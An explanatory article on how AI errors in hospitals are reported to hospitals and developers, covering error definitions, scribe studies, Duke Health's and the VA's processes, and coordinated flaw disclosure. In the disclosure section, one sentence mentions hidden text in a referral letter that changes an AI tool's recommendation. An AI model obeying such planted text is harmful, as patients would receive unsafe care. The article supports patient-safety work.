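# Reporting AI errors in health care to hospitals and to model developers

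## What is reported when AI makes an error in a hospital, and who could receive it

AI error reporting in health care means recording the mistakes that AI tools make in patient care and sending the record to someone who can act on it. It builds on the incident reports that hospitals in many countries have asked their staff to write since around 2000. An incident report is a written account of an adverse event, near miss or error from someone who saw it or suffered its effects. Health officials hoped to copy industries such as aviation, where routine reporting had long been part of safety practice.

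AI tools make it harder to decide where such an account should go. If a nurse gives a wrong dose, the account can go to the hospital, which employs the nurse, keeps the chart and can change the procedure. But if software leaves an allergy out of a note, the hospital has often bought that software from a firm that may have built it on a model another firm trained. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Nicoleta Economou, who works on AI governance at the North Carolina hospital system Duke Health, warned that there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event.

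Reports also serve different purposes, and the World Health Organization (WHO) lists five in *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020): public accountability, responding to the patients and families involved, passing on alerts, gauging risk, and learning. Some of these conflict, because staff file fewer reports when they expect a report to count against someone. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and concluded that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare. Choosing who receives a report therefore partly decides what it is for.

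### Adverse events, near misses and benign errors

Most official definitions depend on whether the error reached the patient and whether the patient was harmed. WHO illustrates this with a blood transfusion. If staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notice before the transfusion starts, that is a near miss. If the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible, WHO calls it a no-harm incident. If the patient dies of a reaction to the blood, it is a harmful incident.

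In the United States, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes its own definitions, called the Common Formats. They are meant for hospitals that report to Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs), which are federally listed bodies that collect safety reports under legal confidentiality. AHRQ (2024) uses "incident" for anything that reached the patient, whether or not it caused harm. The agency also funds PSNet, an online library. PSNet's primer, *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), gives definitions from the research literature and does not represent the agency's views. The US Military Health System has its own glossary entry, Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023).

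| Source | Stopped before the patient | Reached the patient, no harm | Harmed the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Near miss | No-harm incident | Adverse event if preventable, adverse reaction if not |
| AHRQ, Common Formats | Near miss or close call | Incident | Incident |
| AHRQ PSNet | Near miss | Near miss | Adverse event, preventable or not |
| Health.mil | Near-miss event | No-harm event | Adverse event |

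All four agree on how to classify an error that someone catches in time, but they disagree when an error reaches the patient and, by luck, causes no harm. A glossary from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, repeats a PSNet example in which a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin and has no reaction. PSNet counts this as a close call or near miss, while WHO's scheme counts it as a no-harm incident because the drug reached the patient. Two hospitals could therefore file the same event under different headings and each follow an accepted definition. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets conditions for hospitals in the public insurance programs, raised this problem in *AHRQ Common Formats* (2013). It noted that US hospitals have to track adverse events, but their reporting systems vary widely in which events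 they collect and how they define them.

WHO and PSNet also differ on preventability. WHO limits "adverse event" to preventable harm, while PSNet includes unavoidable harm, such as a stroke during a justified and properly performed heart examination. The wider sense suits AI better because the person who files a report rarely knows yet whether the harm was preventable. From here on, an adverse event is an event in care that harmed a patient, whether or not anyone was at fault. A near miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but that someone caught before it reached one, and a no-harm event is an error that reached a patient but did no harm.

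"Benign error" has no official definition, and it appears in neither WHO's glossary nor the American definitions in the table. The term is useful because AI tools produce many wrong outputs that don't matter. Here it means a wrong AI output that did no harm and, in that case, carried little risk of harm. The definition is limited to the particular case because the same error can be trivial in one note and dangerous in another. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an ambient scribe in a Dutch cardiology clinic that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Any doctor would see that something had gone wrong. If the software had substituted the name of another real drug, a tired doctor might have signed the note.

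An adverse event may also involve AI without any AI error. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that a technically correct recommendation can still harm patients, such as when a tool flags more people than the referral clinic can see. Some official language is already broad enough to allow for this. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) define a patient safety event in *AI Safety in Health Systems* as any process, action or omission that causes or could cause harm. They note that guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, extends the idea to unsafe recommendations and declining performance.

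### The tools

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, then had two AI models try to refute the suspected errors in the resulting 565 notes. After this check, 31.3% of the notes still contained at least one verified failure. The failures clustered in allergies and medication, invented patient identities, and physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls. The 31.3% figure calls for some caution because the share of notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97% in a sample, depending on how strict a standard the reviewers applied, and the study used no live patients.

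Comments from doctors using AI scribes in clinics show a similar mix of serious and trivial problems. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted the remarks that doctors in a large US hospital system had typed into their scribe app. Of the safety-related remarks, 18.5% were about drug names, doses and instructions, and another 15.6% were about wording, misspelled names and how the note referred to patients.

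AI image readers mark or measure findings on X-rays, scans and live video from procedures such as colonoscopy. They err by missing something or flagging something harmless. A doctor may dismiss a false alarm, or it may lead to more scans and a biopsy.

Decision support is usually built into the electronic health record and turns a patient's data into a risk score, an alert or a suggested treatment. Tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, are a common example. According to Joyce and colleagues, models built from skewed historical data may underestimate the risk in non-white patients, leading to fewer alerts and later treatment. Some newer decision support relies on large language models, which generate text. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe its use in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation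 in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Sixty-seven of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. But the number of bad outputs can be very different from the number of injured patients. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after two weeks and reported no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the tool.

Chatbots answer questions that clinicians or patients type in. In tests, language models have given potentially harmful wrong answers to questions about cancer. Users decide what a chatbot is for each time they use it, which makes it harder to say in advance what would count as an error. The kind of tool also affects who has legal authority over it, since US device law covers some decision support tools but does not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over many documentation tools.

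### Who can see what

Several parties usually stand between the patient and the AI's developers, and each has different information about an error. The clinician is closest to it. A doctor who uses an ambient scribe, for example, heard the conversation and can compare it with the draft. But as Dai and colleagues point out, a doctor who finds a mistake may correct it without reporting it, so a lack of complaints does not show that the drafts were accurate. In their data, doctors left written feedback on fewer than one in a hundred of 50,123 encounters. Patients are in an even weaker position to report errors because they often do not know that an AI tool was used in their care.

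The hospital sees the patient and has the chart, the prescriptions, the test results and the record of what happened in the days after the error. It can also ask the staff what they did. It knows much less about the software. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study in a single medical group, observes that scribe models are proprietary and that outsiders have to judge them by their output. Fox and colleagues could not find a version identifier for any of the three products they examined. A hospital in the same position could say on which day an error occurred but not which release of the software produced it.

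The vendor is the firm that sells the clinical product to the hospital. Depending on the contract, it may hold logs from all its customers, including recordings, transcripts and drafts, so it could notice a fault that occurred at twenty hospitals even if each hospital saw it only once. But the logs generally don't show what happened to the patient, and a draft that omits an allergy looks much like the draft for a patient who has none. Some hospitals build their own tools or develop them jointly with a firm, and so take on part of the vendor's role.

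The model developer, the firm that trained the underlying AI model, is further removed from the hospital, though it may also be the vendor. Where the difference does not matter, "developer" covers both. Public examples of the two being separate are scarce. Cortivus' *Same machine same failures* relays one from an Associated Press investigation of October 2024. The scribe product Nabla, with more than 30,000 clinicians on its platform, ran on Whisper, a speech-to-text model from OpenAI, and researchers had found that Whisper made up passages in roughly 1% of audio snippets. Whisper is open source, so a vendor can run its own copy without sending OpenAI anything. A vendor that rents a model over the internet does send text to the model developer, but the model developer still receives no chart and does not learn about the patient's later health, and a contract may bar it from keeping what it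 receives. The model developer may therefore have no access to the patient or the vendor's logs, even when the fault is in its own model.

Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be spread along the supply chain, and they suggest collecting reports from several kinds of people. Pesticide regulation in the United States works this way. Farm workers, poison centers, doctors and laboratories all contribute reports, because none of them sees the whole path from the chemical to the illness.

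### An allergy in three versions

An invented case illustrates these differences. A woman visits a clinic for the first time, and an ambient scribe records the consultation. She mentions her new address and says that penicillin once made her throat swell.

Suppose the draft note misspells the patient's street and gets everything else right. The error is benign unless something important depends on the spelling, as it would if the clinic posted an urgent test result to that address. The doctor may never notice the misspelling, and unless somebody corrects it or complains, the vendor has no reason to look.

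Suppose an AI-drafted note omits a patient's penicillin allergy, and the doctor remembers it, adds it and signs the note. This is a near miss, but the finished chart is correct, so an auditor who read it later would find nothing to report. The only evidence of the omission is the doctor's memory and perhaps the vendor's logs, if the vendor keeps both the draft and the edited text.

In the last version, the draft omits the allergy and the doctor signs it without noticing. A week later a colleague reads the note, sees no allergy and prescribes penicillin. The woman takes it and her throat closes. This is an adverse event, and the hospital will know that something happened. The vendor has a record of an unremarkable note that a doctor approved, and the model developer may have no record at all.

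The software made the same error in the near miss and the adverse event, and the only difference was whether the doctor noticed it. Other cases fall between these two. While the signed note is in the record and nobody has acted on it, AHRQ calls the missing allergy an unsafe condition, a circumstance that makes a safety event more likely. If the woman takes the penicillin and is not harmed, it is a no-harm event.

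*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that in one case during a simulated test, a scribe that used video as well as sound recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". Humans make comparable mistakes without AI. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* warned that staff had been recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, an unrelated drug with a similar name, and that a patient could die as a result.

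### Who should be told

There are four main proposals for who should receive a report of an AI error. Some people think the hospital should receive it first, because it can examine everything that happened to the patient and change how its staff work with the tool. Others would send the report to the developer, which can correct the software, because a correction can reach every hospital that uses it. Others favor an independent, confidential body because they think staff will speak more freely to an organization that doesn't employ them, sell the product, or punish anyone. Those who favor a government regulator argue that it can compel a firm to act.

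A hospital could use more than one of these routes, and some of these routes already accept reports of AI errors. In August 2026, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors and near misses (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*).

People who favor different recipients tend to disagree on four questions: whether staff notice AI errors, whether anyone can tell from a report that the AI was the cause, whether benign errors and near misses are worth reporting, and whether reporting should be compulsory and the reports public. All four come up in the case of the invented patient. Her doctor signed the note without noticing that her allergy was missing, and a colleague who reads it a week later cannot tell whether the software dropped the allergy or she never mentioned it. Someone would have to spend time reporting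 her misspelled street, and perhaps no one would learn from it. The clinic might describe her reaction to penicillin more candidly if it knew the report would stay confidential, though she and other patients might reasonably want to read it.

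## The case for reporting to the hospital first

The argument for telling the hospital first is that errors in care usually have several causes, and only the hospital can examine the patient, the workflow and the user together. In the invented penicillin case, the scribe's omission harmed the patient only because one doctor signed the note without noticing it and another relied on the note. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose tracing the risk along the whole path, from the information the AI received to how the clinician interpreted the output and what happened to the patient, rather than choosing between blaming the software and blaming the clinician. They call this tool-in-loop attribution. It requires local knowledge, because the same bad output may do no harm in a clinic where a pharmacist checks every prescription and cause serious harm in one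 where nobody does.

The hospital can also act the same day, by telling staff to stop using a tool or by adding a check. A vendor that hosts the software could switch it off too, but it can't arrange for hospital staff to do the work by hand. Many of the remedies that Mui and colleagues list, such as redesigning the workflow or barring the tool from certain kinds of cases, require no change to the AI model. In UTHealth Houston's *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA*, Hardeep Singh, a patient safety researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, also put much of the responsibility on local organizations, saying they would need robust governance and testing of their own.

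A report that goes to the hospital first can still go to others afterward. Mui and colleagues present hospital review as a supplement to model monitoring and government oversight. One hospital may also see a given failure only once.

### How Duke Health and MedStar do it

Duke Health staff report safety events involving AI through the reporting system they already used, so they don't need a second one. In the procedure Joyce and colleagues describe, a clinician or patient relations employee opens the usual safety event form and marks a flag if an AI tool played a part.

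Every AI tool at Duke has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for it. When a flagged report comes in, a clinical reviewer for AI and a monitor from the AI governance team join the ordinary safety review. They and the owners then carry out a root cause analysis, a structured investigation of why an incident happened that looks for faults in the system rather than someone to blame. At an event covered by Healthcare Innovation, Economou said that the reviewers work with the owners but make their own determination. This independence matters because an owner may have built the tool or persuaded colleagues to adopt it.

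The clinical reviewer then records what happened, how severe it was, the root cause, the response, and any harm that could have followed but didn't. The owners make the changes, and severe events go to the leaders of AI governance.

Staff can send lesser concerns, such as a confusing screen or a tool that doesn't fit the way a clinic works, to a separate inbox. These concerns go into a central repository, where the misspelled street in the invented case would probably belong. Dashboards show the hospital's leaders how many issues, safety events and severe safety events have come in, broken down by tool, location and severity. Duke normalizes the counts. Without an adjustment like this, a scribe that doctors use a thousand times a day would look worse than a tool they use ten times, only because it had more chances to go wrong.

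Duke's AI governance covers more than 100 algorithms, including some that Duke built itself. But in March 2026 Economou said Duke was still introducing the flag, so it is too early to know whether the flag brings in reports that the old form would have missed.

MedStar Health, a hospital system in Maryland and Washington, has a simpler approach that lets staff indicate in the ordinary safety report that AI has caused a problem or might cause one. Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's center for human factors research, called this a weak solution because staff may attribute an AI problem to something else, but he thought hospitals needed some immediate way to report. MedStar is also working toward regular tests of its AI tools. Ratwani compared them to an evaluation in which Leapfrog, a nonprofit that grades US hospitals, checks whether a hospital's software warns doctors about dangerous orders.

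The two systems look much alike to the person filing the report, but Duke has gone further in specifying who must respond. AHRQ has suggested that hospitals add AI categories to their incident reports and train risk managers to recognize how AI might contribute to harm or hide its source.

### Morbidity and mortality reviews for AI

A flag gets a report to the right people, but they still need a method for working out what happened. Mui and colleagues use one from surgery, the morbidity and mortality conference, where surgeons review complications and deaths, ask what they could have prevented and agree on changes. These discussions are meant to be blameless, so that people describe their own mistakes honestly.

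AI makes such a meeting harder to run. A surgeon can usually explain an operation weeks later, but a vendor may have updated an AI tool since the event, and the output may have depended on instructions or settings that nobody in the hospital can see. Asking the tool the same question again may produce a different answer. Mui and colleagues therefore emphasize saving evidence early. Their process starts with detecting the event, followed by a standard intake form, evidence preservation, a review by people from several disciplines, and follow-up on any changes the reviewers choose. It covers near misses as well as harm, including events in which an AI contribution is plausible but uncertain.

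The clinician fills in the intake form's twelve fields. Several are ordinary, such as the setting and the user's role. Others are specific to AI: the name of the tool, the prompt or data it was given, and the output. The clinician also records what a safe output would have been, what was wrong with the actual one, what harm could have followed, and any guideline or study that supports this judgment. Describing the safe output helps a reviewer who wasn't there see the error.

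Investigators add technical details if they can get them, including the version and settings, whether logs exist, and whether monitoring should have caught the problem. They also compare what the clinician was doing with the use the hospital approved, because a doctor might have pasted a patient's details into a consumer chatbot. If some of this information is missing, Mui and colleagues would continue the review and record the gap as a weakness that the hospital may need to fix. For example, a hospital that could not find its AI scribe's version number would have a finding to follow up, even if the review found nothing else.

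Reviewers then classify the event in four linked parts: trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action. Mui and colleagues illustrate this with methotrexate, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week and which can kill them if they take it every day.

In their example, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis sees a new primary care doctor. Her outside records list 10 mg of methotrexate by mouth, with folic acid, but not how often she takes it. Her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, and she asks for a refill. Her blood counts and liver tests are normal. The doctor gives these details to an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic. The assistant recommends refilling the methotrexate at 10 mg daily, with routine monitoring and blood tests in six weeks.

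If the intended dose was 10 mg a week, she would be taking seven times that amount. The possible harms include liver damage, a fall in blood cell counts, infection and death. A safe output would have identified daily dosing as a dangerous error, warned of toxicity and told the doctor to verify the schedule before refilling. The assistant's instructions also required it to name any missing information that a recommendation depended on.

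| Part of the chain | What reviewers record | The methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | Records with no dosing schedule, and a pill bottle that said "daily" |
| Mechanism | How the AI, or the workflow around it, produced the risk | The model deferred to a wrong outside source and missed the difference between daily and weekly dosing |
| Clinical pathway | How this affected care, or could have | An unsafe recommendation that could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it |
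| Corrective action | What should change | An automatic check on methotrexate frequency; a step to verify the medication history; a warning when outside records for high-risk drugs are incomplete; pharmacist review of high-risk refills; monitoring of similar refills |

Separating the parts keeps reviewers from stopping at the AI's wrong dose. The trigger was an incomplete transfer of records, which would remain a hazard even if the hospital removed the AI. A fixed rule in the ordering software could catch a daily methotrexate order whether a doctor or an AI suggested it. A hospital could make most or all of these changes itself, which supports the case for telling it first. But none of them involves telling the vendor or Anthropic, so another hospital using the same model would still face the same risk. Mui and colleagues do list vendor escalation among the possible remedies elsewhere.

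Mui and colleagues tried the classification on this case and four more, including an antibiotic that interacts with the blood thinner warfarin and a contraceptive refill for a woman who had had a blood clot. Two clinicians classified each case on all four parts and agreed on all 20 classifications.

The agreement shows little about how the method would work in a hospital. Mui and colleagues generated the illustrative cases by prompting language models, so they had the exact input and output, which a hospital often lacks. The errors were also clear. The raters' initials, SB and PM, match those of Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, two of the paper's four authors, and people who devise a scheme are likely to apply it in the same way. The classifications are free text, so it is unclear what counted as agreement. Even perfect agreement would not show that the reviews prevent errors. Mui and colleagues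 acknowledge that the framework still needs prospective validation, a test on new events as they occur.

### What a hospital should do with a report

A report also creates work that can't wait for a committee to investigate, such as protecting the patient. In the near miss, the doctor did this by adding the missing allergy before she signed the note. If she had already signed it, the hospital would need to correct the chart and make sure that nobody had prescribed penicillin in the meantime. Economou warned that an AI tool can repeat an error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognizes it, so the hospital should also check other notes that the same scribe drafted around that time.

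The hospital also has to save what went into the tool and what came out. For a scribe, that means the recording or transcript, the draft, and the note as the doctor signed it. If the vendor holds these, the hospital should ask it to keep them before they are routinely deleted. Mui and colleagues expect the clinician only to start the review and help preserve an account of what happened, not to investigate the technical details. Sebin and Karaman Sebin would add how the user responded to the output, which group of patients the error affected, and whether it happened again. Where possible, they would also include the number of times people used the tool (the exposure denominator), which is needed to turn a count of errors into a rate.

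Next, the hospital has to decide whether to keep using the tool. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to settle this before they introduce a tool, asking, "Who has the authority?" Several people may share it. A doctor can override a bad output on the spot, but suspending the tool across a unit is a bigger decision, and someone also has to decide when it is safe to bring back. Health Data Management suggests that hospitals assign each decision in a written protocol and test the protocol with drills.

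Suspending a tool also causes problems. Doctors can type their notes when an ambient scribe goes offline, though they will fall behind. If a sepsis alert goes offline, a nurse who has come to rely on it may notice a deteriorating patient later than before. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend that a hospital set safety thresholds in advance, decide what it will do when a tool crosses one, and prepare a substitute workflow. Without such a plan, staff may leave a faulty tool running because they have no other way to do their work.

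When the hospital investigates, it is judging a tool that it chose, paid for and perhaps built, and it may find it easier to conclude that a doctor was careless. Joyce and colleagues try to limit this conflict of interest by keeping the people who oversee a tool separate, where possible, from the people who deploy it. Mui and colleagues want the review body to be independent of AI development and vendor relationships. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, a society of surgeons, recommends including patients on the governance committee, along with clinicians and AI experts. These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved except the patients would probably still work for the hospital.

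Telling the patient gets much less attention. Neither the process that Mui and colleagues describe nor the steps that Duke has published include it. Yet the woman who reacted to penicillin has a strong claim to know why it happened. Knowing would also let her ask other clinics to correct any copies of the faulty note they received. If the doctor fixes the draft before signing, there is much less to tell the patient.

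An honest explanation would have to mention the scribe, and she may not know that the clinic used one. Accounts from veterans suggest that practice varies. In Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026), a spokesman for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said doctors ask permission before using an ambient scribe. One Navy veteran said he had refused when a nurse asked him, while an Army veteran said nobody had ever asked him. Jon Retzer of Disabled American Veterans, an advocacy group, said patients may learn little about how AI influenced a decision even when a clinician made the final call. These few accounts concern whether patients hear about AI at all, and they don't show how often hospitals tell patients about AI errors.

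The person who filed the report should get an answer too. Mui and colleagues want every review to produce a corrective action with a timeline and a person responsible, which the hospital could then share with the doctor who reported the missing allergy. If the hospital decides to change nothing, it can explain why.

Finally, the hospital has to decide who else needs the report. Joyce and colleagues recommend a defined channel to the vendor that includes the tool's clinical owner. Mui and colleagues would set a threshold in advance for telling vendors, regulators and the hospital's own leaders. In Australia, the Victorian Department of Health's *Roles, Responsibilities and Escalation Pathways for AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) sets out who is responsible for AI incidents in public hospitals and how staff should escalate them. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence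 in Victorian Public Health Services*, that guidance also covers when a hospital must take an issue to the department or beyond.

### A health system without a process

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced AI tools in its national health system for veterans before it had a formal way of reporting their errors. It authorized staff to use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information, and clinicians could copy the output into health records. In January 2026 the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), told the head of the health system in a memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks. The officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

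In WMAR-2 News' *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* (2026), Inspector General Cheryl Mason said each clinician was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a problem. The VA's Maryland health system replied that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make care decisions. That reply doesn't address the complaint, since a doctor can make every decision herself and still have nowhere obvious to report a bad AI summary.

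The inspectors published their full findings in June in VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). They had searched the VA's safety reporting system for any mention of AI and found none, though the system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The tools had probably made mistakes. One VA discussion site about them had 10,997 active users in 90 days. The inspectors also cited a study that found a 1.5% rate of invented content in AI-written clinical documents, and 44% of that content could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

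The patient safety center's AI lead gave the inspectors a more likely explanation: a safety manager might classify an event by what happened to the patient and leave out the AI. A penicillin reaction, for instance, would be recorded as a drug reaction. The center had asked in 2025 to add AI to the system's list of causes, but the VA shares the system with the Defense Department's health agency, and the request had not led to a formal decision. The VA also couldn't identify which records staff had written with AI, so it couldn't search them for unreported errors.

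The VA classed its ambient scribe as "high-impact", a federal category that triggers safeguards such as testing before deployment and continued monitoring. It did not give the chat tools this label, even though staff used them for similar work. Of 79 clinical prompts that staff shared in one internal app, 56 were for writing clinical notes. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and pointed to federal instructions to avoid unnecessary bureaucracy. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than find existing pages.

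The inspectors interviewed officials but did not survey clinicians, and neither document describes a patient injured by the chat tools. Their evidence concerns the lack of a reporting process, and the VA largely accepted it. Officials gave the patient safety center a seat on an AI committee and planned to add an AI category to incident reports and train staff to recognize AI-related events. They aimed to carry out the recommendations by April 2027.

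### Hospitals without the staff

A system like Duke's takes a lot of people. More than 100 algorithms need owners, reviewers have to understand both medicine and AI, and someone has to maintain the dashboards. Joyce and colleagues concede that many health systems lack the expertise and infrastructure, and they warn of an "AI divide" between rich and poor organizations. Large organizations can be short of staff too. The VA's National AI Institute, one of two groups leading the department's health care AI work, had three staff members, according to the January memorandum.

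Some hospitals have focused on the stage before deployment. Joyce and colleagues describe Bryan Health, a hospital system in Nebraska, where five groups covering areas such as clinical care, security and law have each written a 12-question assessment for proposed AI tools. Bryan Health was still working out how to oversee the tools once they were in use.

Supporters of hospital reporting answer that a smaller hospital can use a simpler process. It probably already has someone who reads incident reports and could review AI events too. For a product it bought, the hospital can name someone in its IT department as the technical owner, as some hospitals already do. Joyce and colleagues would accept simple feedback for low-risk tools, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, with occasional reviews. Mui and colleagues allow reviewers to complete a case from the clinical record alone if the technical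 details aren't available.

Hospitals can also share some of the work. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals and sends each hospital an analysis. Joyce and colleagues propose that the government reward safety work through Medicare's quality measures and provide technical support to hospitals with fewer resources.

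These answers work better for the immediate duties than for the investigation. A small clinic that discovers the missing penicillin allergy has enough staff to correct the chart, call the patient and stop using the scribe. It may also notice that its doctors sign notes too quickly. But it will probably have to ask the vendor why the software left out the allergy and whether the next version will do the same.

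## The case for reporting to the developer

A hospital that finds a fault in its ambient scribe can protect its own patients, but the same software may be making the same mistake at every other hospital that uses it. This is the main argument for reporting the fault to the developer, and it applies even more to the model developer than to the vendor. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products that use the same technology.

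A vendor could notice errors that are too rare for a single clinic to recognize as a pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI scribe leaves a spoken allergy out of one note in 10,000. A clinic that writes 5,000 notes a year would see this error about once every two years, and would probably blame chance or the doctor. A vendor with 200 such clinics would have about 100 of these notes in its logs every year. But an omission produces no error message, so the vendor is unlikely to find them unless somebody tells it what to look for, and one clinic's report could be enough.

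The developer can also correct the software itself. If forty hospitals each add a pharmacist's check instead, their staff all do extra work because of a fault that the developer could fix.

Hospitals can stay involved when errors are reported to the developer. Joyce and colleagues assign most of the work to hospitals, but they also want vendors to disclose updates that may affect safety and to investigate problems jointly with their customers. For tools that count as medical devices, US law already requires hospitals to report some serious events to the manufacturer.

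### How software security handles a flaw

The argument comes from computer security, where outsiders often find flaws they can't repair in other people's products. A researcher who discovers a way into a company's servers could tell only the company, which might do nothing. If she publishes the discovery at once, attackers may use it before anyone can stop them. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise. She reports the flaw privately, the company acknowledges the report and gets a limited time to fix the flaw, and then the details become public.

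The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the organizations that run this process, acts as a go-between for researchers and vendors. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the researcher sends the report to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others, and the vendor works on a remedy, ideally a software patch. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds later phases for making the flaw public and encouraging people to install the patch, since a patch protects only those who install it.

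A publication deadline gives the vendor a reason to act. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established technical standard. A vendor can ask CERT/CC for a different date, but ignoring the report doesn't prevent publication.

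This process needs changes before it suits clinical errors. A security flaw stays private at first because publicity could help an attacker. But an AI scribe can omit an allergy without being attacked, so keeping the error private for 45 days would protect no one, and doctors at other hospitals would keep signing notes without knowing what to check. For most clinical errors, the developer should therefore warn its customers before it has a fix. Secrecy still makes sense for a flaw that someone could exploit, such as hidden text in a referral letter that changes what an AI tool recommends.

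Repairing a language model also differs from repairing a security flaw. A security flaw is often in particular lines of code, and the attack stops working once the vendor rewrites them. A language model may make a given error only some of the time, and retraining it to prevent one error can introduce others. A developer that says it has fixed the problem may only mean that the error is now rarer.

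### The proposal to report AI flaws in the same way

In 2025, 34 researchers proposed extending this system to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks, like the language models inside some scribes. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarized the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which said that many researchers never report the flaws they find, while others tell only one developer. This is a serious gap because similar models often share flaws. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre said that people usually either email the developer and never hear of the flaw again or denounce the firm on social media.

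The group wants everyone to use a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy the flaw violates. Tags would help the developer decide what to handle first. If the flaw is a bad output, the reporter would also estimate how often it appears for relevant prompts. A vendor could provide this estimate, but a doctor who saw only one bad note couldn't.

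Security programs often accept only flaws that an attacker could use. Longpre and Appel want developers to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness too, and to consider "flaw bounties", payments to outsiders who find problems. They also ask for a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's rules. Without that promise, broad terms of service can deter testing by banning "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. The promise would matter more to a hospital that wanted to run a thousand test conversations through its scribe than to a nurse who notices an error, who has little need of it.

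The most ambitious part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including firms that supply data, host models or build applications. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. A clinic knows which AI scribe it uses but often doesn't know which model it runs on, so a center that could trace the connection would save the clinic from investigating.

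### What the developer should do with a report

In the invented case, the clinic tells its vendor that an AI-drafted note omitted a penicillin allergy that the patient had mentioned aloud. The vendor should first acknowledge the report, name the person handling it, say when the clinic will hear more and ask whether anyone was harmed. It should handle the missing allergy before a misspelled street name, even if the doctor caught the omission, because another doctor may miss a similar one.

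The vendor then has to save its files on the consultation before its systems delete them, and record the model's version, instructions and settings. Developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) said they needed to know the model, its version, how the person had accessed it and from where, since local laws differ. Most of the reporting forms the researchers examined either had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open-ended box. A clinic may not know any of these details, so the vendor has to look them up.

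Engineers need the exact input to reproduce a reported error, because a small change to the input can make the error disappear. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) describes how Judy Gichoya, a radiology professor at Emory University, asked Google's MedGemma model two different questions about the same rib X-ray. The model correctly identified the problem when she included details about the patient, but described a normal chest when she only asked what it could see.

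Even with the exact input, the vendor may not be able to reproduce the error. Suppose the scribe omits the allergy in one of every 200 drafts it makes from this recording. An engineer who replays the recording 20 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the error (1 − 0.995²⁰), and would need about 600 replays for a 95% chance. Twenty correct drafts therefore wouldn't show that the clinic was mistaken, and the vendor shouldn't close the case because of them.

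The saved files can also show where the allergy disappeared:

| Where the allergy is present | Where it is missing | Likely source of the fault | Who may need to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Transcript | Speech recognition | The speech model's developer, or the vendor |
| Transcript | Draft note | The language model, or the vendor's instructions to it | The model developer, the vendor or both |
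| Draft note | Patient's chart | The transfer into the health record | The vendor, or the firm that makes the record software |

Suppose the transcript contains the words "penicillin" and "swelled", but the draft note lists no allergy. The vendor could then search other customers' records for visits where the transcript mentions an allergy and the draft doesn't. It could also look for drafts to which doctors added an allergy before signing, because each of those edits may be a near miss that nobody reported.

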